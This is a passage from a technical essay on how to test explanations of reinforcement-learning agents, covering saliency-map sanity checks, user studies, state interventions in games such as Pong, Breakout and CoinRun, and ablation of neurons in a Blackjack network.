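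The researchers also trained ordinary networks on the screen images. These averaged 16.4, compared with 14.6 for a human and −20.7 for random play. Importance maps, which mark the parts of the image that most affect the network's choice, highlighted the agent's paddle, the ball and the opponent's paddle. A person would watch the same three objects, so the maps seemed to show that the agents played for the right reasons.

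When the researchers then made the opponent's paddle invisible while it went on playing, the scores of both the ordinary agents and the SCoBots fell to the level of random play. But an image without the second paddle is unlike anything in training, and that alone could disrupt a network. Delfosse and colleagues also tested a version where the paddle stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, and they treat the results from both versions as evidence against the maps. A SCoBot retrained without the opponent in its inputs scored 17.5 in the normal game and could also play with the opponent hidden, so the shortcut was not necessary for good play.

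The importance maps highlighted the opponent's paddle, which did matter to the networks, but it was a mistake to conclude that the agents followed the ball and aimed it past the opponent. An agent that mainly follows the ball and one that depends on the opponent could both produce a map highlighting all three objects, so L is close to 1 for these two explanations. For the SCoBot's tree, intuition would have favoured the wrong account, because the true one sounded absurd.

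### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Estimating L requires finding out how convincing explanations are when they can't be right. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did something close to this for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A *saliency map* is an importance map laid over an input image. They noticed that some saliency maps look very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using any network.

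In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working from the output layer down to the input, and redrew the maps after each step. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. If a method's maps depend on what a network has learned, they should change considerably in both tests.

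The simplest method, the gradient, measures how much a small change to each pixel would alter the output. Its maps changed when layers of the network were randomised, and so did those of GradCAM, which applies the same idea to the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomised.

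The results for two other methods, gradient × input and integrated gradients, show why judging maps by eye is unreliable. After the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, a person could still make out the photographed bird in the maps. But when the researchers included whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

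Multiplying a network's gradient by its input can produce a map that outlines the object in an image, even when the network's weights are random. Take the function f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient is (w₁, w₂), and the gradient times the input is (w₁x₁, w₂x₂). If x₁ is 0, the first entry is 0 whatever the weights are. In an image of a white digit on a black background, where black pixels have the value 0, the map is therefore blank everywhere except on the digit.

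Later work qualified the verdicts on particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps for the trained networks differed visibly from those for a random network. The result of the check therefore depends on the task. If an image contains only one object, its outline may be a reasonable map for any competent network, and a method that only traces edges will produce the same map. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail the check for reasons other than ignoring the weights, but accepts that a good method should be sensitive to the weights.

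Researchers still use the randomisation check as a minimum requirement. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, lists it as a test of whether explanations are correct. The reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes the result of at least one randomisation check and a separate measure of faithfulness. The separate measure is necessary because a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent them.

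A researcher could run a similar experiment on Jiang and colleagues' neurons. They would apply the same search to the trained Blackjack network and an untrained copy, label each formula, mix the two sets of labels, and ask Blackjack players which ones make sense. The untrained network has not learned a strategy, so any label that describes one must be false. If players accepted 80% of the trained network's labels and 70% of the untrained copy's, the ratio would be about 1.14. That would only be a rough estimate of L, because some of the trained network's labels would be false too.

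### How well people judge explanations

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can use explanations to identify an agent's goal. They trained four DQN agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward, so they knew which goal each agent had. The goals were eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. The researchers then showed 100 participants a game state with an explanation of one agent's decision and asked which of the four goals the agent had.

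Each participant answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation:

- a video of what the agent did after a similar moment in its training
- a description and chart of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps
- a sentence describing its next action
- a saliency map

Participants also said how confident they were in each answer, and afterwards rated how well each kind of explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal. The published counts are enough to calculate a likelihood ratio for confidence, which is the share of right answers given confidently divided by the share of wrong answers given confidently. The table counts both "confident" and "very confident" answers as confident.

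| Explanation | Correct | Confident when right | Confident when wrong | Ratio | Understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 72% | 63% | 1.16 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 47% | 44% | 1.08 | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 53% | 56% | 0.95 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 49% | 46% | 1.07 | 3.23 |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy, and with 400 answers per explanation, the result for saliency maps is within the range of chance. All four ratios are close to 1. Even for the videos, knowing that someone felt confident would raise the probability of a right answer only from 50% to 54%. Ratings of understanding were no better a guide to accuracy. People rated the next-action descriptions almost as highly as the videos, although they gave nearly twice as many correct answers with the videos. The expected rewards had the second-highest accuracy but the lowest rating.

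The wrong answers suggest that people prefer goals they would have themselves. With the next-action descriptions, participants chose "survive" 144 times and "lose a life" 86 times, although each was the correct answer 100 times. With saliency maps, participants most often said that the agent trying to lose a life wanted to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suspect such a bias but say it needs more research.

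These ratios measure confidence in an answer about a goal, which is not quite the same as finding an account of a neuron plausible. An accurate map of what affects the next action may also reveal little about a long-term goal, so the study doesn't show that the saliency maps were unfaithful. Some participants also found the instructions confusing. But Towers and colleagues report that two earlier studies with different tasks also found high confidence alongside poor performance.

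In a study by Qian and colleagues, 50 people saw states from Ms. Pac-Man together with a decision tree fitted to a network, and had to work out which action the tree would choose. After four questions, they rated their trust in the tree. The researchers scored the answers against the tree's actions, not the network's, so participants could get full marks and report high trust even if the tree completely misdescribed the network.

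The questions also don't fit the tree printed in the paper. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the tree's first split is on feature 13, so they probably belong to a different tree. The features are outputs of an image-processing network and have no known meaning, so participants could only compare numbers with thresholds. The questions therefore test whether people can follow a tree, which is useful to know if the tree will replace the network.

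### What intuition is good for

Human judgement is still useful for deciding what to test. Delfosse and colleagues investigated the opponent's movements because the SCoBot's tree looked odd to them. If they had dismissed the tree as implausible, they would have missed the shortcut. Similarly, a Blackjack player would have objected to labelling neuron 60's hands "almost-lost", and the game's exact values contradict that label.

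Explanations can also legitimately aim to be useful to people. Because the SCoBot's inputs had readable names, the researchers could find the one that caused the problem and remove it. A faithful description with thousands of unnamed conditions would have been much harder to act on. But a study of usefulness should report its results as usefulness, not faithfulness.

People can also provide evidence about faithfulness if researchers ask them to predict what the network will do instead of asking whether they approve of the explanation. Kim and colleagues' automated test uses a language model to make these predictions. With human participants, researchers would show an explanation, present new states, and score each prediction against the network's actual choice. A convincing but false account can fail this test, but so can a faithful one that people can't apply. Correct predictions, like action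 agreement, are not evidence about the mechanism.

Such a study needs a second group that sees the same states without the explanation, because experts could predict the earlier Blackjack network's actions with 95% accuracy by giving the textbook answer every time, missing only the 14 states where the network errs. A good explanation should make a difference mainly in those 14 states. If only the group with the explanation predicts that the network sticks on a 17 with a usable ace, that group probably learned it from the explanation.

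## Changing the state and watching the network

Researchers can also test an explanation directly on the network with a *state intervention*. They change part of the state, run the network again, and record whether the neuron's activation or the action changes. For example, to test the claim that a Blackjack agent sticks because its hand is high, they would lower the hand and leave the rest of the state unchanged.

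### Conditions for a clean test

The changed state should be legal, meaning that the game could produce it. A Blackjack network will output Q-values for a sum of 8 with a usable ace, but no such hand exists. Training never included this state, so the network's output for it is poor evidence of how the agent plays.

Only one feature should change. This is usually easy in Blackjack but can be impossible in LunarLander, where a researcher can't put a leg on the ground without also lowering the craft.

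The researcher should write down the prediction before running the network, because afterwards it is easy to find a story that fits any result. They also need controls, which are changes that should make no difference if the explanation is right. For neuron 28, whose formula is "the sum is 17 to 21", lowering the sum from 20 to 18 is a control. If the neuron also switched off at 18, its switching off at 14 would hardly support the formula.

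### Testing claims based on saliency maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, used state interventions to check what people had concluded from saliency maps of Atari agents. They sort interventions on images into three classes:

| Class | Pixels | Game state | Concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise too faint for people to notice |
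| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Mirroring the screen |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes | Moving the agent to a new position |

In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention is meant to change one thing but accidentally changes other relevant things. The last two classes depend on the concept. For example, lowering a Blackjack hand from 20 to 18 preserves "the hand is high" but not "the sum is 20".

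Most saliency maps are made by blurring or masking a patch of the image and measuring how much the network's output changes. The game would never draw the altered image, so the network's response to it may have little to do with normal play.

Atrey and colleagues started with 90 papers and collected 46 claims from 11 of them. Each claim used saliency maps to interpret an agent. All 46 equated the highlighted regions with the agent's focus, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only 3 had further experimental evidence. For one of these, Annasamy and Sycara had added a pellet beside a path that a Ms. Pac-Man agent followed in training. The agent left the pellet alone and repeated its old moves, which supported their suspicion that it had memorised positions. Other claims were untestable as stated, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

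Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own on agents trained with A2C. They used Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games whose state researchers can edit, so the game itself renders the altered images.

The first claim concerned Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy rows of bricks. Once there is a tunnel through the bricks, the ball can reach the top rows. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, so people have said that agents aim at it. The researchers shifted the bricks sideways, expecting the highlighting to follow the tunnel, but it grew weaker when the tunnel moved left and stronger when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern. The highlighting depended on location as well as on the tunnel, which undermines the map as evidence of aiming. The researchers did not test the aiming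 itself, which would require recording where the agent sends the ball.

The second claim concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The maps highlighted the displayed score, which suggested that the agent used it as a guide to its route. The researchers altered the display in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at one value for the whole game
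- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

All four changed the reward the agent collected, usually because the agent died early, but the highlighting of the score barely changed. For maps that mask whole objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but its table gives p-values far below 0.05 for three of the four. Even so, the correlations are weak, and the largest accounts for less than 8% of the variance. Some of the correlation may be an artefact, because the researchers set saliency to 0 after an agent died, and an early death also lowers the reward.

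So the display did affect the agent's play, and the maps couldn't show how. But the agent may not have been using the score as a guide. A score that doesn't match the rest of the screen is unfamiliar, and that alone might have disrupted the network. An equally large change to an irrelevant part of the display would have been a useful control.

The third claim was that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies, based on saliency maps that seemed to highlight enemies more when they were close. The researchers tested this on 1,000 recorded frames and again after moving the enemies. They report no correlation between distance and saliency in either case, but their tables show some for maps made by blurring patches of the image. In the recorded frames, all five enemies had correlations between −0.19 and −0.32, meaning that closer enemies were highlighted somewhat more. When the researchers changed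 the distances, only one enemy's correlation was clearly different from zero, at −0.126. Something else that varied during the game, such as where on the board the encounters happened, may have produced most of the original correlation.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but not for explaining behaviour. Their experiments cover one training method and two games, but their survey separately found that researchers rarely tested the claims they drew from the maps.

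### Later tests

Researchers have since made such tests more systematic. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) describes itself as the first computational comparison of how faithful different saliency maps are for deep reinforcement learning agents. It applies Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation checks and measures whether the pixels a map marks as most relevant influence the agent's decision.

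In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) created over 200 variations of Atari games by overwriting values in the games' memory. Most make the game easier. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and in one variation the cars stand still. They tested variations of 17 games, and every type of agent scored worse overall on these than on the original games.

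A lower score could simply mean that a variation was harder. As a control, 128 people each practised one of 15 games, then played the original and a variation for 15 minutes each. People adapted far better than the agents did, so added difficulty is probably not the cause, but the actual cause remains unknown. For example, one variation moves the shields in Space Invaders by as little as one pixel, and an agent might fail because it relied on a shortcut or because its image processing is brittle.

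FAX, Kim and colleagues' system for checking explanations, makes up to three state interventions for each doubtful claim and then labels the claim. It is *corroborated* if the action changes as predicted, *refuted* if, for example, removing a supposedly critical feature leaves the action unchanged, and *inconclusive* if the test is invalid or ambiguous. The inconclusive label is valuable because it prevents a failed test from counting as support.

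The rule for refutation can be too strict, though, because a feature may shift the Q-values without changing which is highest. On a Blackjack hand of 20, a sensible agent sticks whether the dealer shows a nine or a five. Someone who tested only that hand might conclude that the agent ignores the dealer's card, even if the card changes the agent's action on a 15.

### Moving the coin in CoinRun

The CoinRun experiment mentioned earlier is among the clearest uses of a state intervention. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Three accounts fit the agents' behaviour on these levels equally well: they go for the coin, move right, or go to the wall.

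With the coin moved to random reachable positions, the agent generally ran past it, which contradicts the first account. It still avoided enemies and obstacles, whereas an agent confused by an unfamiliar picture would have played badly, as the Pong agents did when their opponent disappeared.

The agent still touched the coin in many levels, so Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible to estimate how often that would happen by accident. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar comparison. Its standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but this is weak evidence of coin-seeking because a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference could come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues' agent also missed the coin a little less often than their baseline, so the coin may have had a slight influence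 on it.

Making the wall permeable separates "moves right" from "goes to the wall". In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going through, which supports "moves right".

A different part of the same network gave a different result. The agents were trained with PPO, which uses an *actor* to choose actions and a *critic* to estimate future reward. In 950 images from different stages of a level, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of the level, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference. With the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent passed through. "Values reaching the wall" may therefore describe the critic accurately but not the actor.

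Small changes in training can also make the rejected account true. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, agents missed it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and found that agents trained with the coin in the rightmost fifth of the level could collect it anywhere in the level. An explanation that is true of one CoinRun agent may therefore be false of another trained in almost the same way.

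### The dispute over the CoinRun network's internals

Before these experiments, Hilton and colleagues had examined a CoinRun network in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), and the network appeared to assign value to the coin. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a blog post about the new results, reports that this network also runs past a moved coin. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the article's tools to levels with moved coins, they found that the coin generally no longer received positive value and that none of the features they extracted detected coins independently of their surroundings. They called these results "somewhat inconclusive".

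In a comment on the post, Jacob Hilton agreed that the agent is best described as heading for the end of the level, but questioned the internal analysis. The method first selects the most important directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of neurons, and then measures how much each contributes to the estimated value. The researchers had used the modified levels for both steps. A direction that detects coins might still have added some value on those levels, but too little to be selected, and the analysis would then have missed it. Hilton suggested selecting the directions on normal levels and measuring their contributions on the modified ones.

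He also noticed that the network had been trained on the original CoinRun, while the modified levels came from a slightly different version of the game, so the intervention had changed more than the coin's position. Even if a coin direction did contribute less in the modified levels, it might be less active there (the encoding claim), or the critic might rely on it less (the effect claim). Moving the coin can't distinguish between these explanations.

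### Jiang and colleagues' perturbation tests

Jiang and colleagues support their formulas with similar tests, which they call targeted perturbations. They start from a state where a neuron's formula holds, change one number in the state so that the formula no longer holds, and record the neuron's value before ReLU and the agent's action. The last column of the table shows the neuron's output multiplied by the difference between its two weights, where a negative value means the neuron pushes the agent toward hitting.

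| Neuron | Change of state | Neuron's value | Action | Push toward sticking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | (20, 9, 0) to (14, 9, 0) | 2.044 to −1.030 | Stick to hit | 0.44 to 0 |
| 13 | (6, 9, 0) to (17, 9, 0) | 2.042 to −6.891 | Hit to stick | −0.94 to 0 |
| 17 | (15, 9, 0) to (15, 5, 0) | 1.069 to −0.921 | Hit to stick | −0.12 to 0 |

The LunarLander test of neuron 5 used a craft slightly to the right of the pad. Changing the craft's horizontal position from 0.27 to −0.24 lowered the neuron's value from 4.00 to −4.48, and the agent switched from firing the left engine to the main engine. The paper concludes that the formulas "genuinely capture the network's decision-making logic".

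The Blackjack states are legal, and each test changes a single number. However, these tests add little evidence of encoding beyond the Jaccard similarities. The network has no memory, so its response to (14, 9, 0) is the same whether the game deals that hand or a researcher types it in. The sample used for formula matching probably contained all six of these states. State interventions add more evidence when they produce situations missing from the data, like a coin in the middle of a level.

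The changes are also too large to locate the point where a neuron switches. Neuron 28 is on at 20 and off at 14, which fits "the sum is at least 15" as well as "at least 17". The point where a straight line between the two recorded values crosses zero gives a rough estimate. This is a sum of 16.0 for neuron 28 and a dealer's card of 6.9 for neuron 17, both in line with the formulas. For neuron 13, it is a sum of 8.5, although the formula covers sums up to 10. The neuron's response may not be linear, but hands of 9 and 10 would have been a better test than 17.

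Neuron 5's formula makes an even stranger prediction, given that the neuron helps to control horizontal position. In the paper's first version, the formula is false for the moved craft because the craft's position lies between −0.25 and 0. If the craft moved further left, to −0.26, the formula would be true again, so the neuron should fire. A single extra run would test this.

### Every neuron receives the new state

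The tests are much weaker evidence of what the neurons do to the action. Let D be the Q-value of sticking minus the Q-value of hitting. The agent sticks when D is positive. Changing the state from s to s′ changes D by

D(s′) − D(s) = Σᵢ (wᵢ,stick − wᵢ,hit) · [max(0, zᵢ(s′)) − max(0, zᵢ(s))].

The sum covers all 64 neurons in the layer, but each test reports only one. Jiang and colleagues don't publish the Q-values, but if the network's estimates are accurate, the exact values calculated earlier show roughly how much D changes. Between (20, 9, 0) and (14, 9, 0), D falls by about 1.72, of which neuron 28 accounts for 0.44 and other neurons for the rest. Between (6, 9, 0) and (17, 9, 0), D rises by about 0.38. Neuron 13 adds 0.94 by switching off, so the other neurons would together have lowered D by about 0.56.

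According to the published formulas, raising the sum from 6 to 17 should affect more than one neuron, because it makes neuron 13's formula false and neuron 28's formula true. Both changes favour sticking, so the result can't show which of them, if either, was responsible. In this sense the intervention is fat-handed, even though it alters only one number.

The third test also limits claims about neuron 28, because the agent sticks on (15, 5, 0), where that neuron's formula is false. If the neuron is inactive there, as its formula implies, it can't be the only thing that makes the agent stick, though it may still push toward sticking when it fires.

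It would also be surprising if the actions had not changed in many such tests. Consider an invented network that follows the optimal policy, and count every legal change of one number that makes a formula false:

| Neuron | Number to change | Possible changes | Changes that alter the optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Player's sum | 900 | 80% |
| 13 | Player's sum | 650 | 56% |
| 17 | Dealer's card | 672 | 15% |

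These percentages come from the game's rules and don't depend on any neuron. A neuron with equal weights to both actions could have the same formula as neuron 28, and breaking that formula would still change this network's action 80% of the time. The test reported for neuron 17 is unusual, because on most hands replacing a strong dealer card with a weak one doesn't change the best action.

Jiang and colleagues report one change from each row and don't say how they chose it. Even if they had picked all four of their tests at random, including the one in LunarLander, four successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. They would need far more cases to support their claim that violating a neuron's concept "reliably" switches it off.

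### Testing all the states

Blackjack is small enough to remove the problem of selection. The 280 states form 3,340 pairs that differ in exactly one number, and because both members of each pair are among the 280, a researcher needs to run the network only 280 times. For neuron 28, the formula predicts a switch in 900 pairs and no switch in the other 2,440, which serve as controls. Two error rates then summarise the result:

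- the share of the 900 pairs in which the neuron fails to switch
- the share of the 2,440 controls in which it switches anyway

The control changes should also be the same size as the change being tested. Lowering a hand from 17 to 16 crosses the formula's boundary, while lowering it from 18 to 17 or from 16 to 15 does not. If neuron 28 detects high hands as described, it should switch in the first case and not in the other two, for every dealer's card and with or without a usable ace.

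This can reveal errors that are hard to see in an average. Suppose the explanation is that the neuron fires on hands of 17 to 21, but the neuron fires only on those hands and misses 8 of the 20 states with a sum of 17. The Jaccard similarity between the two over all 280 states would still be 0.92, yet the explanation would fail 40% of the tests that lower a 17 to a 16.

LunarLander has too many states to list, so a researcher would sample starting states from many separate landings. From each one, they could move the craft across the screen in small steps, keeping the other features fixed and discarding impossible positions. This would show whether neuron 5 switches back on at −0.26. The error rates should have a margin of error based on the number of landings rather than frames.

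The researcher should also record the action in every pair. In some pairs, the neuron will change but the action won't. Against a dealer's five, for instance, a network that plays well sticks on both 17 and 16, although neuron 28 should fire only on 17. Many such pairs would refute the claim that the agent sticks only when neuron 28 fires. But even if the neuron and the action always changed together, the player's sum could be affecting each of them separately. To measure the neuron's own effect, the researcher has to keep the hand at 20 and change the neuron.

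## Removing neurons: ablation

*Ablation* removes a neuron's contribution without changing the state. If the agent then acts differently, the neuron was necessary for its action in that state. This tests the effect claim more directly than a state intervention does, because the other neurons in the layer keep their values.

### What to put in the neuron's place

A network can't leave a neuron out of its sums, so the researcher has to replace the neuron's output with some other value, c. In the Blackjack network, let D again be the Q-value of sticking minus that of hitting. After the replacement,

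new D(s) = D(s) − (wᵢ,stick − wᵢ,hit) · [max(0, zᵢ(s)) − c].

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the three common choices of c:

- *Zero ablation* uses 0. It assumes that an output of 0 carries no information.
- *Mean ablation* uses the neuron's average output over a set of reference states. It assumes that the average is neutral.
- *Resampling ablation* uses the neuron's output in another state, drawn at random. It assumes that this value carries no information about the current state, and the researcher averages the results over many draws.

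The ablation methods also differ in what they remove. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resampling ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference set. Neuron 6 fires on most Blackjack hands, so part of its contribution is nearly constant and favours sticking. Zero ablation removes that constant part, while mean ablation keeps it.

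Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling can all produce activations that never occur in play. Neuron 28 usually outputs 0, but not when the hand is 20, so setting it to 0 there can produce such an activation. Mean ablation can give a neuron a value it never takes. For example, if a neuron outputs only 0 or 2, its mean lies between them. Resampling always uses a value the neuron has produced in play, but that value may not occur together with the other neurons' current values.

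The choice of replacement value can change the agent's action, as neuron 28 shows. A straight line through its two recorded values gives an average output of about 0.55 over the 280 states. On a 15 against a nine, where the neuron should output zero, mean ablation would add 0.55 × 0.214, or about 0.12, in favour of sticking. Hitting leads by only 0.07 there, so the agent would stick, even though the neuron had contributed nothing to its original decision. Resampling could give neuron 28 its value from a hand of 20 while the agent holds a 6. That would add 0.44, and the agent would stick even though one more card can't take it over 21.

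Li and Janson call this *spoofing*, the insertion of false information, and distinguish it from *deletion*, the loss of true information. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions. They tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model, which had to complete a sentence with the right person's name. For the median component, the least damaging constant caused 11% of the damage from zero ablation, 33% of the damage from mean ablation and 18% of the damage from resampling. The rest of the damage from those three methods was due to spoofing, since the constant contains no more information about the input than their replacements do.

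### Three Blackjack neurons by hand

Jiang and colleagues did not ablate their neurons, but we can predict the effect from their published numbers if we assume that the published weights connect the neurons directly to the Q-values and that the network's Q-values are close to the exact ones calculated earlier. Zero-ablating a neuron removes whatever it contributed to the chosen action's lead over the other action.

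| Neuron | State | Action | Lead of that action | Neuron's contribution | Lead without the neuron | Predicted action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | (20, 9, 0) | Stick | 1.61 | 2.044 × (0.371 − 0.157) = 0.44 | 1.17 | Stick |
| 13 | (6, 9, 0) | Hit | 0.25 | 2.042 × (0.811 − 0.352) = 0.94 | −0.69 | Stick |
| 17 | (15, 9, 0) | Hit | 0.07 | 0.12 | −0.05 | Stick |

All three neurons had passed the same perturbation test, in which changing the state switched off the neuron and changed the action. Yet removing neuron 28 should leave the action unchanged, removing neuron 13 should reverse it, and the result for neuron 17 is too close to predict.

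The last two columns also show how far off the second assumption can be before each prediction fails. The prediction for neuron 28 holds unless the network underestimates the lead of sticking by more than 1.17, and the one for neuron 13 holds unless it overestimates the lead of hitting by more than 0.69. An error of 0.05 is enough to change the result for neuron 17.

The choice of replacement makes no difference for neuron 28 in this state. Its output can't go below 0, so no value it could take would remove more than 0.44. For neuron 13, any replacement below about 1.5 reverses the action. Its average is almost certainly lower than that, because it fires in at most 23% of states and would have to average over 6.5 when it fires to reach 1.5. For neuron 17, the replacement has to be below about 0.4 to reverse the action. If the neuron usually outputs about 1.07 when it fires, as it does here,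 its average is between 0.38 and 0.48, so mean ablation might or might not reverse the action. The neuron is silent in at least 55% of states, so resampling would reverse the action in at least 55% of draws.

A hand of 17 would test neuron 28 better than a hand of 20, because sticking on 17 against a dealer's nine leads hitting by only 0.13. The straight line puts the neuron's value there at about 0.5, which contributes 0.11 to that lead. Removing the neuron would then leave sticking just ahead, but the estimate is rough, so someone would have to run the network to see whether the choice changes.

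### Controls

If removing a neuron changes the agent's behaviour, the researcher needs to know whether removing any other neuron would have had the same effect. The usual control is to ablate the same number of randomly chosen neurons. With 64 neurons in the layer, a researcher can test the other 63 one at a time. For the five neurons in Jiang and colleagues' table, there are 7.6 million possible sets of the same size, so the researcher would have to use a random sample of a few hundred sets as the control.

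The random neurons must also be active. Zeroing a silent neuron changes nothing, so a control group full of silent neurons would make almost any other neuron look important. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a study of robot policies, therefore draws its random controls only from live features. (The features are activation patterns that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the policy.)

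Another control is to ablate the neuron where the account predicts no change. For example, *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) describes neurons, in a network trained to solve Sudoku puzzles, that each detect when only one digit remains possible in a particular cell and promote that digit. If this account is right, removing one of these neurons should lower the network's score for the correct move in the neuron's cell, but hardly affect scores for moves in other cells on the same board.

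A hand of 20 is a better control for neuron 28 than a hand below 17, because at 20 the neuron fires but contributes too little to change the action. Ablating it there should lower D by 0.44 while the agent continues to stick. If the neuron is already silent below 17, zero ablation changes nothing there, so passing the test would only confirm the formula.

### When nothing changes

A neuron may affect the action even if removing it leaves the action unchanged. On a 20 against a nine, sticking leads by 1.61, and overturning that lead would require removing four neurons like neuron 28. Every neuron in the layer could therefore seem unnecessary when tested alone, even though the agent sticks only because of their combined effect. Recording the Q-values as well as the action avoids this problem, because D falls even when the action doesn't change.

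Removing neurons from a deeper network may barely change its output, because later layers compensate for the loss. Researchers call this *self-repair*. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) removed layers from a language model and measured how much the later layers compensated. At the layer with the strongest relationship, compensation explained 92% of the variance in the changes between the intact and the ablated network. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traced part of the effect to individual neurons. In one case, after a single component was removed, 1,000 neurons in the final layer accounted for about half of that layer's total change. The rest was spread over many small changes, which suggests more than one mechanism.

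A network can appear to compensate for a removed neuron without having any mechanism that detects the damage. Suppose that one neuron adds 10 to an answer's score, and a later neuron reads the first one's output and subtracts 3. Removing the first neuron also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 7 instead of 10, and the later neuron seems to have made up for part of the loss.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found this pattern in four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their normal value to their value on a statement with the opposite answer, and measured how the contributions of 81 later components changed. For 68 of them, the contribution changed roughly linearly, with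 a reliable slope. The contribution of a backup that switched on after damage would have stayed flat and then risen. Of the 68, 52 were "counterweights" that also opposed the main neurons in the intact model, and the other 16 passed the signal on. The researchers studied only one task and selected components whose outputs are linked to words for truth and falsity, so other components may well behave differently.

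They also criticise the standard ablations for removing a different "dose" of the signal from each input. This also happens in Blackjack, where zeroing neuron 28 removes 2.044 on a hand of 20 but perhaps 0.5 on a hand of 17. Lowering the neuron's value in steps and recording D each time would be more informative than a single replacement.

The neurons in Jiang and colleagues' table are in the last hidden layer, so there are no later neurons to compensate for them. If removing one of them has no effect on the action, self-repair can't be the reason, as it could be for a neuron in the first hidden layer.

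Counterweights also complicate tests of completeness, in which a researcher ablates every neuron that an account does not mention. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that in such a test on language models, the prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when the removed parts were set to zero, but in only 3% when they were resampled. Most of what those models compute pushes against the predicted word, so zeroing everything outside the account removes that opposition and makes the account look more complete than it is. When the researchers instead removed the parts in the account, the results of the three kinds of ablation agreed to within seven percentage points.

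### When a lot changes

A large drop in performance doesn't confirm the account of a neuron either. Suppose neuron 6 outputs 1 whenever it fires. Its weights favour sticking by 0.27, so removing it would lower D by that much on most hands. The agent would start hitting on a 17 against a nine, where sticking leads by 0.13, and on a 15 against a five, where it leads by 0.22, and would play noticeably worse. But removing a neuron that had the same weights and output 1 on every hand would do the same damage on those hands, even though that neuron encoded nothing.

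In one part of the robot study's policy, zeroing any one of the three top-ranked features reduced the robot's success rate by a similarly large amount. The paper interprets this as broad sensitivity to interference, not as evidence that each feature has a specific role.

A neuron may also have several roles. The formula for LunarLander's neuron 41 combines height, speed, rotation and leg contact. If ablating the neuron for a whole landing made the craft crash, the loss of any of these signals could be the cause. Ablating it only while the craft is high up, or only while it is moving fast near the ground, would help to separate their effects.

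Ablating the same neurons during another task can also help show whether their role is specific. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for one task while the model did a different one. If the neurons have a specific role, ablating them should reduce performance more on related tasks than on unrelated ones, whereas general damage to the model should reduce it on both.

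*The Emergence of Abstract and Episodic Neurons in Episodic Meta-RL* (2021) compares the effects of removing two groups of neurons from an agent with a memory. Removing "abstract" neurons increased the number of steps the agent took before fixating. Removing "episodic" neurons left this number largely stable until nearly all were gone, but removing even a small share of them reduced performance on the first trial by 30%. General damage wouldn't produce that difference. The two groups' effects aren't fully separate, though, because removing abstract neurons also gradually lowered first-trial performance.

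### One action or a whole episode

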